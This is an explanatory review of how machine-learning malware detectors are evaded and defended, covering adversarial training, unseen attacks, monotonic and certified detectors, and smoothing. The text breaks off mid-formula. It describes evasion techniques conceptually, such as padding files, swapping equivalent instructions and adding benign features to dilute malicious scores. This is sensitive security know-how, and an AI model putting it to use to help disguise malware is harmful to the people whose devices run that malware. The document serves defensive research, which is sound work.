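# Do defenses for malware classifiers hold against attacks they were not trained on?

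## Malware classifiers, evasion attacks and adversarial training

Malware is software written to harm the people whose devices run it. Antivirus products have long detected it by matching files against signatures of known samples. A malware classifier instead learns from a large collection of files labelled malicious or benign, then scores each new file by how strongly it resembles the malicious ones. A *static* classifier computes this score without running the file. Malware authors can alter their files to lower the score, and defenders can then add such altered files to the training data. It is much less clear whether this training also protects against other kinds of alteration.

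### From a file to a score

Malware classifiers differ first in how they turn a file into numbers. For Windows programs, the most common method is to compute a fixed list of measurements chosen by human experts. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of about 3.2 million files, uses 2,568 numbers per program. These cover the file's size and entropy (a measure of how random its bytes look), how often each byte value occurs, counts of informative strings, header fields, details of its digital signature, and the warnings a parser raises when the file is malformed. A learning algorithm called LightGBM then builds several hundred small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs to get the score.

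Android detectors often use a simpler kind of list. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) targets one such detector, DREBIN, in which every feature is a yes-or-no entry, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. A linear support vector machine gives each feature a weight and sums the weights of those present. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) counts 1.5 million possible DREBIN features, keeps the 10,000 most distinctive, and compares this representation with RAMDA, which has only 379 features.

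A neural network can also work on the raw bytes instead of the expert's list. The standard example is MalConv, which Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, trained on 12.5 million Windows programs. It takes in up to 2 MB of a file and converts each byte into eight numbers. It then runs 128 learned filters over consecutive windows of 500 bytes and keeps only the strongest response of each filter, and a final layer combines those responses into a score. Some researchers lay the bytes out as an image and use an image classifier, and this representation prompted the work in *Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation* (2019).

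A classifier's score becomes a verdict only once someone picks a threshold. The EMBER2024 test set holds 303,000 malicious and 303,000 benign files. Joyce and colleagues report that the LightGBM model detects 94.48% of the unaltered malware (its clean true-positive rate) at the threshold where it wrongly flags 1% of the benign files (its false-positive rate). That works out to roughly 16,700 missed samples and 3,000 false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more of the malware but raise more false alarms. Many practical tasks need false-positive rates below 0.1%, because a 1% rate means ten thousand false alarms a day on a network that scans a million benign files daily.

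The threshold also affects security because it determines how far an attacker must lower the score. A detector can look hard to evade just because its developers set it to flag almost everything, so a robustness figure is difficult to interpret without the operating point.

### Evasion and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack alters a malicious file, or its features, at test time so that a classifier labels it benign. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Unlike poisoning, which tampers with the training data, evasion leaves the classifier unchanged. Experimenters usually start with malware that the model detects and report the attack success rate, the share of those samples that the model misses after the alteration. Others report robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples that the classifier still labels correctly.

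Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker is assumed to have. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each input number. Pierazzi and colleagues assume an attacker with "perfect knowledge", who also knows the training data and the feature set. They justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works. A black-box attacker can only submit files and observe the output, which may be a score or just a verdict.

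Bostani and colleagues argue that a better-informed attacker is not necessarily more dangerous to a malware classifier, because the strength of an attack also depends on the changes it can make to a file. An attacker who knows the model fully but can make only a limited set of edits may do worse than one who knows nothing about it but can make many kinds.

### Feature space and problem space

A malware classifier converts a file z into a vector of numbers, x = φ(z). The files make up the problem space, and the vectors make up the feature space. An attacker working in feature space looks for a change δ that makes the classifier label x + δ benign. For images, finding δ is most of the work, because the attacker can set the pixels directly. For programs, the attacker must still build a working file whose features are x + δ. The mapping φ has no inverse, because many files can share the same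 vector and many vectors correspond to no file.

An attacker who knows which feature to add can rarely add it alone. For example, adding a system call to an app also requires valid arguments and the code the call depends on, and these register as features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additions *side-effect features* and write them as η. The classifier therefore scores x + δ + η, where x is the app's original feature vector and δ is the intended change. In general, the attacker cannot work out η in advance, and it may raise or lower the score.

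The same paper proves two results that connect problem space and feature space. First, a problem-space attack on a given file exists only if a feature-space attack exists within the constraints that the domain puts on feature vectors. Second, the converse holds if the attacker can realise every permitted feature change exactly, which is seldom possible with software. The first result is encouraging for defenders because it means that a model that resists every permitted change in feature space also resists attacks that use real files, but only if the defender sets the constraints widely enough to cover whatever real attackers can do.

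### What makes an altered file realisable

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that a designer of a problem-space attack should state openly. An adversarial example that meets them is *realisable*.

An attack depends first on the available transformations, which are the edits the attacker can make automatically. In much of the literature, attackers can add material to a file but not remove any. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) noted this restriction in then-recent attacks. Adding is the cautious choice because it leaves the original code in place.

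The altered program must also keep its function, and this requirement is where software differs most from images. A Windows program has a fixed structure of headers and sections, and Suciu and colleagues point out that an arbitrary change to its bytes may break the malicious behaviour or stop the program from loading. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues count function as preserved if both versions behave the same on every test in a chosen suite. This check can miss changes in behaviour that the suite doesn't test.

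The third constraint, plausibility, requires that a human analyst would accept the file as an ordinary file of its type. This is hard to check automatically, so researchers sometimes rely on experts' judgement.

The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing. A defender may strip unused code or otherwise clean up a file before classifying it, so an attack's changes must survive that step to have any effect. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an early Android attack by Grosse and others does not meet this constraint. It adds entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The app still works, but a defender can find and remove the permissions it never uses. Bostani and colleagues raise a similar doubt about attacks that add bytes to non-executable parts of Windows files. A defense that does well against such examples may be stopping only changes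 that a simple filter would have removed.

### Six attacks that recur in the evidence

Of the six attacks that researchers use most, PGD and JSMA work only on feature vectors and don't guarantee that the result corresponds to a real file. PGD comes from research on images, where *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard tool. The other four attacks, PK-Greedy, EvadeDroid, AIMED and MalGuise, produce actual programs. Pierazzi and colleagues built the attack that later papers call PK-Greedy, and Bostani and colleagues describe EvadeDroid alongside it. For Windows, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) uses AIMED, and *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) describes MalGuise.

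| Attack | What it alters | Access it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | The feature vector, in repeated steps along the gradient | White-box |
| JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) | The feature vector, at the entries with most influence on the output | White-box |
| PK-Greedy | An Android app, by adding code from benign apps | White-box, with perfect knowledge |
| EvadeDroid | An Android app, within the realisability constraints | Black-box, verdicts only |
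| AIMED | A Windows program file, keeping its behaviour | Black-box |
| MalGuise | The control-flow graph of a Windows program (the map of which blocks of code can follow which) | Black-box |

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the model's average error small on the files as they are. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the error small on the worst permitted version of each file. Mądry and colleagues put it in one formula, which for a training set of n examples comes to this:

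$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\; L(x_i+\delta,\; y_i;\; \theta)\Big]$$

Here, xᵢ is one training input, yᵢ is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss L grows as the model favours the wrong label more strongly. The perturbation set S contains every change δ that a given attacker may make, and xᵢ + δ is the input after one of those changes. The inner "max" selects the change that causes the highest loss, so solving it means finding the strongest attack that S allows. The sum, divided by n, averages this worst-case loss over the training set, and the outer "min" selects the θ that makes the average smallest.

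The protection the formula offers depends on S, the set of versions of a sample that the attacker may use. For images, S usually allows a small change to every pixel. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts S to yes-or-no malware features by letting the attacker add any absent feature but remove none. With three features, a sample [1, 0, 0] then has four permitted versions, counting the original. With m features, of which k are present, a sample has 2^(m − k) versions. An app with 100 of 10,000 features present has 2^9,900, far too many to list. Bostani and colleagues limit the attacker further with a perturbation budget, a cap on the number of features that may change. A budget of five additions makes S much smaller, but still leaves the same app with about 8 × 10^17 versions.

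Al-Dujaili and colleagues also adapted adversarial training for malware detection by applying the inner maximisation only to malware. They left benign files unaltered because developers of benign software have no interest in getting their programs flagged.

In practice, the trainer works in batches. For each batch, it runs an attack on every malicious file against the current model, computes the loss on the altered files together with the benign ones, and adjusts θ to reduce that loss. The attack on the next batch runs against the updated model, so it has to find new weaknesses. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies the adjustment step when the loss is smooth and the attack has found a true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly in a modern network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure still works well on images.

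### Adversarial retraining

Adversarial retraining is simpler than adversarial training. Dyrmishi and colleagues define retraining as running an attack once over the training set, adding the resulting examples to the original data, and training the classifier again on the enlarged set. It works with any learning algorithm, including decision trees, which have no gradient. Adversarial training repeats the attack throughout training and, by the estimate they cite, takes 8 to 10 times the computing resources of normal training.

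The weakness of retraining is that its adversarial examples were made to fool the original model. Learning them moves the classifier's decision boundary, and running the same attack on the new model may find evasions that the fixed examples didn't cover. Bostani and colleagues list many malware studies that used retraining, most of which mainly aimed to present a new attack. Retraining is easy to confuse with adversarial training in this literature because papers sometimes call both methods "adversarial training".

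### One attack stands in for the maximum

If a trainer could solve the inner problem exactly, a small worst-case loss over S would mean that no change in S fools the model, whichever attack looks for it. Mądry and colleagues stress this as the formula's main attraction, since the protection covers a whole class of changes rather than a list of known attacks.

But nobody computes that maximum for a large network and a large S. Instead, the trainer runs a particular attack and uses whatever change it returns. The loss at that change is at most the true maximum, so training reduces a lower bound on the maximum. Even when that bound is close to zero, the loss can be high elsewhere in S.

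How much it matters that a model was trained against only one attack depends on how strong that attack is. On two image datasets, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. That finding may well not carry over to malware, because when features are binary, following the gradient gives fractional values that don't correspond to any program. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried four ways of turning the gradient into permitted changes. The choice affected how robust the trained model was, and a method that rounds at random did best.

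Computing time further limits which attacks defenders can train on. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiments, PGD produced an adversarial example in 0.002 seconds, while AIMED took 45.3 seconds, more than 20,000 times as long. Bostani and colleagues cut the time for realisable Android examples from over 200 seconds to about one second by computing them in feature space, but a single pass through the training data with PK-Greedy could still take around 15 hours. Defenders therefore tend to train either on a fast attack whose examples may not match any real file, or on a modest number of examples from one realistic attack.

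In adversarial training, the model learns from the examples that the chosen attack finds. Al-Dujaili and colleagues use the term *blind spots* for regions where a model's decision boundary is wrong because no training example lay there. A different attack may move a malware sample into a blind spot, where training has not corrected the model's errors.

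## What counts as an unseen attack and an attack-agnostic defense

Researchers use "unseen attack" for tests of very different difficulty. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack "unforeseen" if the image classifier was not trained on it. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) proposes a stricter definition, under which an attacker is unforeseen only if the set of perturbations they use at test time includes all those the defender trained on, plus others.

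Their definition follows from how worst-case loss behaves. If T lies inside S, the worst loss over T can't exceed the worst loss over S, so a defender who has made S safe has also made T safe. If T contains S, the worst loss over T is at least as high and may be much higher. Dai and her co-authors point to an image defense that did well on several supposedly unforeseen attacks, but had been trained on an attack that was stronger than any of them and whose perturbation set contained a large part of theirs.

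Malware attacks often fit neither case. One attack may add bytes to the end of a file while another rearranges its code, and neither perturbation set contains the other. It is therefore more useful to ask what is new about the attack.

### Degrees of novelty

The smallest change that makes an attack unseen is a larger perturbation budget. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) converted Windows programs into images and trained detectors against PGD with a limit of 2/255 per pixel, which is two steps on a 255-step brightness scale. They then attacked the same detectors at 8/255. The attack could change the same pixels and had the same access to the model, but the detectors lost much of their robustness.

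An attack can also be unseen because it searches for the same kind of change in a different way. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) reviews attacks that only add padding bytes to a program. Some choose the bytes by following the gradient, and others use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates candidates and tests them against the detector. The genetic attack is unseen to a detector trained on examples from the gradient attack, even though both attacks choose from the same altered files if they can add the same amount of padding.

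A better search can still make an attack much more successful. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) changed only one step of an existing gradient attack on Android feature vectors, the step that rounds fractional values to 0 or 1. The modified attack had a success rate of 68.36% against one adversarially trained detector, compared with 26.10% for the next-best rounding method.

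*REPLICANT* (2026) divides its attackers by search method. Some learn a general policy for altering files, and others optimise each file separately. It reports that training against its policy-based attacker also protected classifiers from an "unseen attacker". How much this shows depends on whether the two attackers could make different changes to a file or only searched for the same changes in different ways.

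An attack can also use a type of change outside the perturbation set used in training. A training set of padded files, for example, does not include MalGuise's changes to the control-flow graph. It also leaves out two other attacks that Li, Akil and Bertino describe, one that replaces instructions with equivalent ones and one that moves chunks of code elsewhere in the file. Rullo gives a more extreme case, in which a ransomware family switches from encrypting files directly to encrypting them through another running process. This goes beyond evasion as defined here, because the malware's authors have changed how the program works instead of disguising it. Training on disguised copies of the old version may not help much against the new one.

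The attack may also fall under a different threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes. Li, Akil and Bertino used white-box PGD on the image that the detector reads and black-box MalGuise on the program file, and found that robustness to one did not carry over to the other. The two attacks differ in both access and the kind of change, so we can't tell from this result alone which difference was responsible.

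*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) comes closer to isolating the effect of the attacker's knowledge. It tests an Android detector against attackers with perfect knowledge, with limited knowledge, and with only enough information to imitate benign apps. The imitation attack was less effective, as expected. So a defense may face an easier test under a new threat model than under the one it was prepared for.

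An adaptive attack is usually the hardest test because the attacker designs it against the specific defense. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi study Android systems in which a second model runs alongside the malware detector and flags inputs that look adversarial. An *oblivious* attack only has to make the malware detector classify malware as benign, while an adaptive attack must also keep the second model's score below its alarm threshold. Such a system can stop many unseen oblivious attacks and still fail against an adaptive one.

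Claims that a test is adaptive also need checking. Li, Akil and Bertino describe their 8/255 test as simulating an adaptive attacker. But their PGD attack uses the defended model's gradient at both 2/255 and 8/255, so the 8/255 test adds only a larger budget.

These degrees can combine, and they don't form a strict order of difficulty. A large enough increase in the budget may hurt a detector more than a weak attack of a completely new kind.

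### Why the degree has to be named

A detector trained at an attack budget of 0.50 and tested at 0.51 has, strictly speaking, faced an unseen attack, and so has one whose opponent spent months studying it. Either could accurately be called "robust to unseen attacks" if it withstood the attack, but a defender would learn much about how the detector handles a determined opponent only from the second test.

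When a paper tests a model against only a few attacks, the choice of attacks can determine whether the defense appears to work. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended image classifiers against 180 attacks, covering nine types at 20 strengths each. The defenses did reasonably well on average, but every one of them did worse than random guessing on its worst attack.

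The same benchmark sorts experiments by which attacks the defender knew. With *full knowledge*, the defender could train on every attack in the test. With *partial knowledge*, the test includes both known and unknown attacks, and with *no knowledge*, it includes only unknown ones. Rullo notes that the few earlier evaluations of adversarial training for malware used the same attack strategies to generate training and test examples. Those are full-knowledge experiments, so they don't show whether the models resist other attacks.

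### Three meanings of "attack-agnostic"

The term "attack-agnostic" is just as loose. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* calls a defense attack-specific if it requires adversarial examples generated by the attack it is meant to stop. It calls a defense attack-agnostic if it needs no such examples and "works against all types of attack methods". The second definition combines how a defense is built with a claim about how well it works.

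A defense built without attack examples can still fail against some attacks. The survey lists distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, as attack-agnostic because it uses no adversarial examples. But *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that distillation had almost no positive effect on robustness and made the classifier weaker against certain attacks. The survey also argues that attack-agnostic defenses are preferable because they are more generic, but building a defense without attack examples doesn't guarantee that it works against all attacks. It is clearer to use "attack-agnostic" only for how a defense was built, which anyone can check, and to test how broadly it protects.

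Li, Akil and Bertino use the word in another sense, for a training procedure that accepts any attack. They start from AdvDA, a detector that keeps up with changing malware by aligning the features of older files with those of newer files, few of which have labels. Their framework fine-tunes it on altered files by minimising

$$L\big(f(g(\tilde X_{\text{old}})),\,Y_{\text{old}}\big)+\lambda_1 L\big(f(g(\tilde X_{\text{new}})),\,Y_{\text{new}}\big)+\lambda_2\,\Omega(\tilde X_{\text{old}},\tilde X_{\text{new}},g)$$

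Here, g extracts features from a file, f classifies them, and Y stands for the correct labels. The loss L measures classification errors, Ω measures how far the old files' features differ from the new files' features, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. The tilde over each X marks files after the transformation the defender chooses, which may be none. The attack affects only these transformed files, so the formula stays the same whichever attack the defender picks.

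Adversarial training in general is attack-agnostic in the sense that Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula doesn't name an attack for the inner maximisation. To train a model, however, the defender has to pick one. Li, Akil and Bertino built five variants, three trained on PGD examples and two on MalGuise examples. Each finished detector is therefore attack-specific, and the three researchers advise practitioners to choose a defense according to the attack they expect.

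A third meaning concerns what the protection covers. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) defines robustness in terms of a set M of transformations that an attacker can apply to a program. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags a program P, it also flags every program P′ that the attacker can make from P using M. In symbols, f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ, where φ computes the features, f computes the score, and τ is the detection threshold.

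If a detector meets this definition, an attacker who stays within M gains nothing from a new search method, full knowledge of the model, or an attack designed around it. A larger budget doesn't help either, because Gimenez and colleagues put no limit on how many transformations the attacker may apply. Only a kind of change outside M can evade the detector, so they make the guarantee conditional on defenders updating M as attackers gain new abilities.

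### Where the main families of defense fall

The table sorts the main families by what their builders take from attacks.

| Family | What the builder takes from attacks | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on one attack | Examples from that attack | Attack-specific |
| Adversarial training on several attacks | Examples from each attack | Attack-specific, though fewer attacks remain unseen |
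| Monotonic models | Assumptions about which changes attackers can make | Attack-agnostic, with protection stated for a whole set |
| Smoothing | Assumptions about the type and size of the change | Attack-agnostic, with protection stated for a whole set |
| Input purification | Depends on what the purifier learns from | Either |
| Detectors of adversarial inputs | Adversarial examples, or none | Either |
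| Ensembles | Nothing, unless the members train on attacks | Either |
| Synthetic training data | Adversarial examples as a starting point, or none | Either |

Training on several attacks is an old suggestion, which *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* made after observing that adversarial training works best against the attacks used in training. Some defenders combine adversarial training with other measures. In *ATWM*, Li, Zhang and Guo (2023) use preprocessing against simple adversarial examples and adversarial training against the harder ones. Such a hybrid is attack-specific as a whole, even if the preprocessing alone is not.

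Monotonic models, whose score can't fall when a feature value rises, need no attack examples if their designers choose features that attackers can only increase. Smoothing methods, such as the one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), combine predictions on many altered or partial versions of an input. Gimenez and colleagues object that existing guarantees for smoothing cover only small changes, while a malware author can easily make a file much bigger. An attack may therefore fall outside the guarantee just by making a larger change.

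In the remaining families, whether a defense is attack-agnostic depends on how it was built. *MalPurifier* (2023) places a purifier in front of an existing Android detector to clean up the input before classification. A purifier trained to undo the changes made by a particular attack is attack-specific, even if the detector behind it was never trained on adversarial examples. The same distinction applies to separate detectors of adversarial inputs. Many are trained on adversarial examples, but *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) treats the task as anomaly detection and looks for images whose statistics differ from those of ordinary images.

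Whether an ensemble is attack-agnostic or attack-specific depends on its members. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* includes an attack-agnostic ensemble of 50 linear classifiers, each trained on a random 80% of the training files and half of the features. For future work, Li, Akil and Bertino suggest combining a PGD-trained detector with a MalGuise-trained one and flagging a file if either detector does. That ensemble would be attack-specific because each detector is trained on a particular attack.

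Synthetic data can also be generated with or without running an attack. Rullo's Phantomware takes the internal representations that a detector computes for benign files and shifts them in directions typical of malware, without using any adversarial examples. Rullo contrasts this with earlier work by Al-Essa and others, who derived synthetic malware from adversarial examples and so had to run an attack first.

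### Borderline cases

Some defenses are not trained on any attack but are still tuned against one. Sec-SVM, the main defense in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, is a linear classifier that limits every feature's weight, so that an attacker has to change many features to move the score. It is trained only on ordinary files, but its designers chose the limits by simulating a perfect-knowledge attack on validation data. From nine combinations of upper and lower limits, they picked the one with the highest value of A + λS, where A is the detection rate on unaltered malware at a 1% false-positive rate and S is the average detection rate as the attack changes more features.

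The same attack strategy is then used in one of the main tests of Sec-SVM, so that test doesn't involve an unseen attack. Still, the attack had little influence on the choice of cap. With λ set to 0.01, S could add at most one percentage point to the total, so the simulation could only affect the choice between caps with nearly the same ordinary detection rate. Sec-SVM is much closer to attack-agnostic than a model trained on thousands of adversarial examples, but tests of it on unseen attacks should leave out the one used for tuning.

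A defense can also build in knowledge of attacks through its features. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand for their monotonic detector. Some record signs of tampering, such as a missing digital signature or a modified DOS stub, the small leftover program near the start of a Windows file. The detector needs no adversarial examples, but its designers knew what existing attacks tend to alter. These two features won't help against an attack that leaves the signature and the DOS stub alone.

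ERDALT, a second detector from the same paper, is attack-specific because it learns from examples of attacks, but it may protect against other attacks too. It uses adversarial examples (1,033 in the experiments) to learn how each transformation shifts a file's features. It then finds combinations of features that the observed shifts can't lower and feeds them to a monotonic classifier. Gimenez and colleagues prove that if the examples cover every shift a single transformation can cause, and the number of such shifts is finite, no sequence of those transformations can hide a detected file, however long the sequence is or however the attacker searches for it. They don't claim a guarantee in practice, because a transformation missing from the examples may shift the features in a way ERDALT didn't learn to resist.

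## What can be proved about attacks not seen in training

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as it concerns the files an attacker can produce and not how the attacker finds them. Let S(x) be the perturbation set of a malicious file x, and suppose that a classifier flags every file in S(x). Any attack confined to S(x) then fails, whether or not the defender trained on it, because it must return a file that the classifier flags.

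In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) define a robustness certificate as a guarantee that a classifier f makes the same prediction throughout a neighbourhood N(x) of an input x: f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x). Testing every altered file to obtain this guarantee is infeasible. Huang and colleagues calculate that it would take more than 10^308 queries to the classifier for a neighbourhood of only 128 single-byte edits.

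Adversarial training doesn't establish the premise either, because it checks only the points that its attack finds. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *DRSM* that adversarial training can't guarantee protection against attacks other than the one used in training. It can't guarantee protection against that attack either, because a run on a new file may end at a point that no training run reached.

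A certificate applies to one prediction on one file, so it doesn't help with unaltered malware that the classifier already misses. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test files that the classifier labels correctly and whose certificates cover a stated amount of change. For attacks within that limit, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy. A file without a certificate may still resist every real attack, because the methods are conservative and often can't determine whether an attack would succeed.

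### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier scores an app by adding a constant to the weights of the features present, and flags the app if the score is above 0. If the constant is −1 and a malicious app has only one feature, weighted +4, the app scores +3 and the classifier flags it.

Attack A adds three harmless features weighted −2, −1 and −1, so the score falls to −1 and the app evades detection. The defender then retrains on the altered app, which we assume sets those three weights to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Attack A now has no effect, but attack B adds two different features, each weighted −2, and the score falls to −1 again.

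A defender who forbids negative weights stops both attacks and every other attack that only adds features. The attacker can still evade detection by removing the feature weighted +4, which leaves only the constant.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Attack A | Attack B | +4 feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Retrained on attack A | +3 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| No negative weights | +3 | +3 | +3 | −1 |

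Removing the feature may be difficult in practice, especially if the malware needs it to work. But the proof covers only attackers who add features, so it doesn't rule out removal.

The weakness in the first two rows is common to many detectors. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that linear models and ordinary neural networks that read yes-or-no features both start by adding up learned numbers for each feature that is present, so enough benign features can cancel malicious evidence that is still in the file. The paper cites an attack by Šrndić and Laskov on a detector of malicious PDF files, in which inserted content reduced scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

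### Monotonic classifiers

A linear model with no negative weights is monotonic, which means that raising a feature's value never lowers the model's score. Decision trees and neural networks can also be monotonic. Gimenez and colleagues prove that a monotonic classifier resists every transformation in a set M if the features are also monotonic, meaning that no transformation in M lowers any of them. If an attacker uses a transformation in M to turn program P into P′, every feature of P′ is at least as high as it was in P, and so is the score.

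The guarantee holds only if adding bytes to a file never lowers a feature's value. EMBER, the predecessor of the EMBER2024 feature list, includes histograms that record proportions, which can fall when bytes are added. If 50 of a file's 100 bytes are zeros, their share is 50%, and adding 100 nonzero bytes reduces it to 25%. A monotonic classifier that uses such a feature has no guarantee against added bytes.

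Gimenez and colleagues tested models on the EMBER features and on the 40 features they picked by hand because attackers would find them hard to lower. They ran eight black-box attacks on 200 detected malware samples per model, and counted a sample as evading if any attack succeeded. The table also gives each model's ROC AUC, the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one.

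| Model | AUC, 40 features | Samples never evading, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Samples never evading, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

On the 40 features, no attack evaded the monotonic models, as the theorem predicts. But attacks rarely or never evaded the unconstrained models either, so most of the robustness to these eight attacks seems to come from the choice of features. The monotonic constraint adds a guarantee that covers untested attacks, but it lowers AUC by 16 to 21 points. On EMBER features, where the guarantee doesn't apply, the monotonic models were slightly easier to evade than the unconstrained ones.

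Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that one can rewrite any robust detector as a monotonic one with suitably processed features. The processing in their proof orders files by the robust detector's own score, so the proof establishes that a monotonic form exists but gives no way to find it without already having the robust detector.

### What monotonicity costs

Monotonic models lose accuracy because benign features can't lower a file's score. In the linear example, a harmless messaging app might have the feature weighted +4 and the three weighted −2, −1 and −1. The original classifier scores it −1 and correctly lets it pass. Without negative weights, it scores +3, which causes a false alarm. The defender can raise the threshold to avoid such alarms, but then some malware will get through.

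In 2018, Incer Romeo and colleagues proposed a malware detector that combined hand-crafted yes-or-no features with a classifier that was monotonic in selected inputs. According to Herzog and colleagues, its detection rate was about 13% lower, which its designers considered the trade-off for security.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied the idea to MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, by forbidding negative weights. In Saha and colleagues' tests, the non-negative version had an accuracy of 88.36%, against 98.61% for ordinary MalConv. The non-negative version also isn't guaranteed to be monotonic. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the problem to MalConv's embedding layer, which converts each byte into eight learned numbers and prevents the network from being monotonic even if those numbers can't be negative. For example, bytes appended to a short file replace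 the filler that brings it up to the network's input length, and nothing ensures that the new bytes have larger learned numbers than the filler. Several studies have evaded the non-negative model by appending content, and Saha and colleagues also found it vulnerable to black-box attacks.

*Mal2GCN* uses non-negative weights in a different kind of network, whose input is a graph of the program's functions. The paper claims a guarantee that if the network detects a piece of malware, adding benign-looking code will not hide it. To evade detection, an attacker would have to change the pattern of malicious behaviour itself.

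Herzog and colleagues claim to have removed most of the accuracy loss on Android. Their detector, MalSets, converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position. Suppose one malicious feature becomes (0.9, 0.1) and one benign feature becomes (0.2, 0.4). The app's summary is (0.9, 0.4), and adding more features cannot lower either value. A monotonic final layer then turns the summary into a score. Taking the maximum is already monotonic, so only this last layer needs the constraint, and the network that converts the features can be trained without it.

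A general text encoder, which stays fixed during training, turns each feature's text into numbers before the network processes it, so MalSets can also use features that didn't exist when it was trained. In the Hypercube collection of 224,965 Google Play apps, 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period never occurred in the training year. Older monotonic detectors with a fixed list of features ignore new strings, including malicious ones.

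In a test over 30 months of apps, none of five families of attack evaded MalSets, and MalSets had the best combination of precision and recall under attack. The attacks ranged from black-box to white-box, but all could only add features. If the code matches the proof, no attack in this test could succeed, so the test mainly confirms that the implementation is correct. Herzog and colleagues put feature removal and obfuscation out of scope. An app that hides a malicious feature from the extractor corresponds to the last column of the linear example.

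### ERDALT: learning which features can't fall

ERDALT, a detector by Gimenez and colleagues, learns from adversarial examples and is designed to combine features that an attacker can lower into features that the attacker can't. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to one system function with a call to an interchangeable one. The first function's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1. If attackers can swap in both directions, they can lower either count, but the sum doesn't change, so a monotonic classifier can use it.

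ERDALT learns such combinations with a linear layer L. For every shift δ that an attack caused in the training examples, training pushes L(δ) to be zero or positive in each output. Because L is linear, the effect of several transformations is the sum of their separate effects:

$$L(\delta_1+\delta_2+\dots+\delta_n)=L(\delta_1)+L(\delta_2)+\dots+L(\delta_n)\ge 0$$

If training covered every possible shift and the constraint holds exactly for each one, the inputs to the monotonic classifier can't fall, so neither can its score. To simplify, Gimenez and colleagues assume that a transformation shifts the features by the same amount in every program. This assumption works for counts but not for proportions, since adding 100 bytes changes the byte proportions of a small file much more than those of a large one.

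In Gimenez and colleagues' tests on EMBER features, the full detector, which combines a linear layer with a monotonic constraint, had an AUC of 93.0% and caught 96.0% of the attacked samples. Without the linear layer, the figures were 87.4% and 71.5%, and with the linear layer alone they were 94.3% and 91.0%. So the monotonic constraint is useful here only once the linear layer has dealt with the fragile features. Even then, at least one attack succeeded on 4% of the samples.

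### Voting over windows

Smoothing methods instead assume that the attacker can both add and replace content, but only to a limited extent. DRSM, Saha and colleagues' version for Windows programs, cuts the file into non-overlapping segments of equal length. A MalConv model classifies each segment separately, and the file gets the majority verdict.

Suppose the attacker changes one continuous stretch of p bytes, known as a *patch*, and each window is w bytes long. The patch can touch at most

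$$\Delta=\left\lceil \frac{p}{w}\right\rceil+1$$

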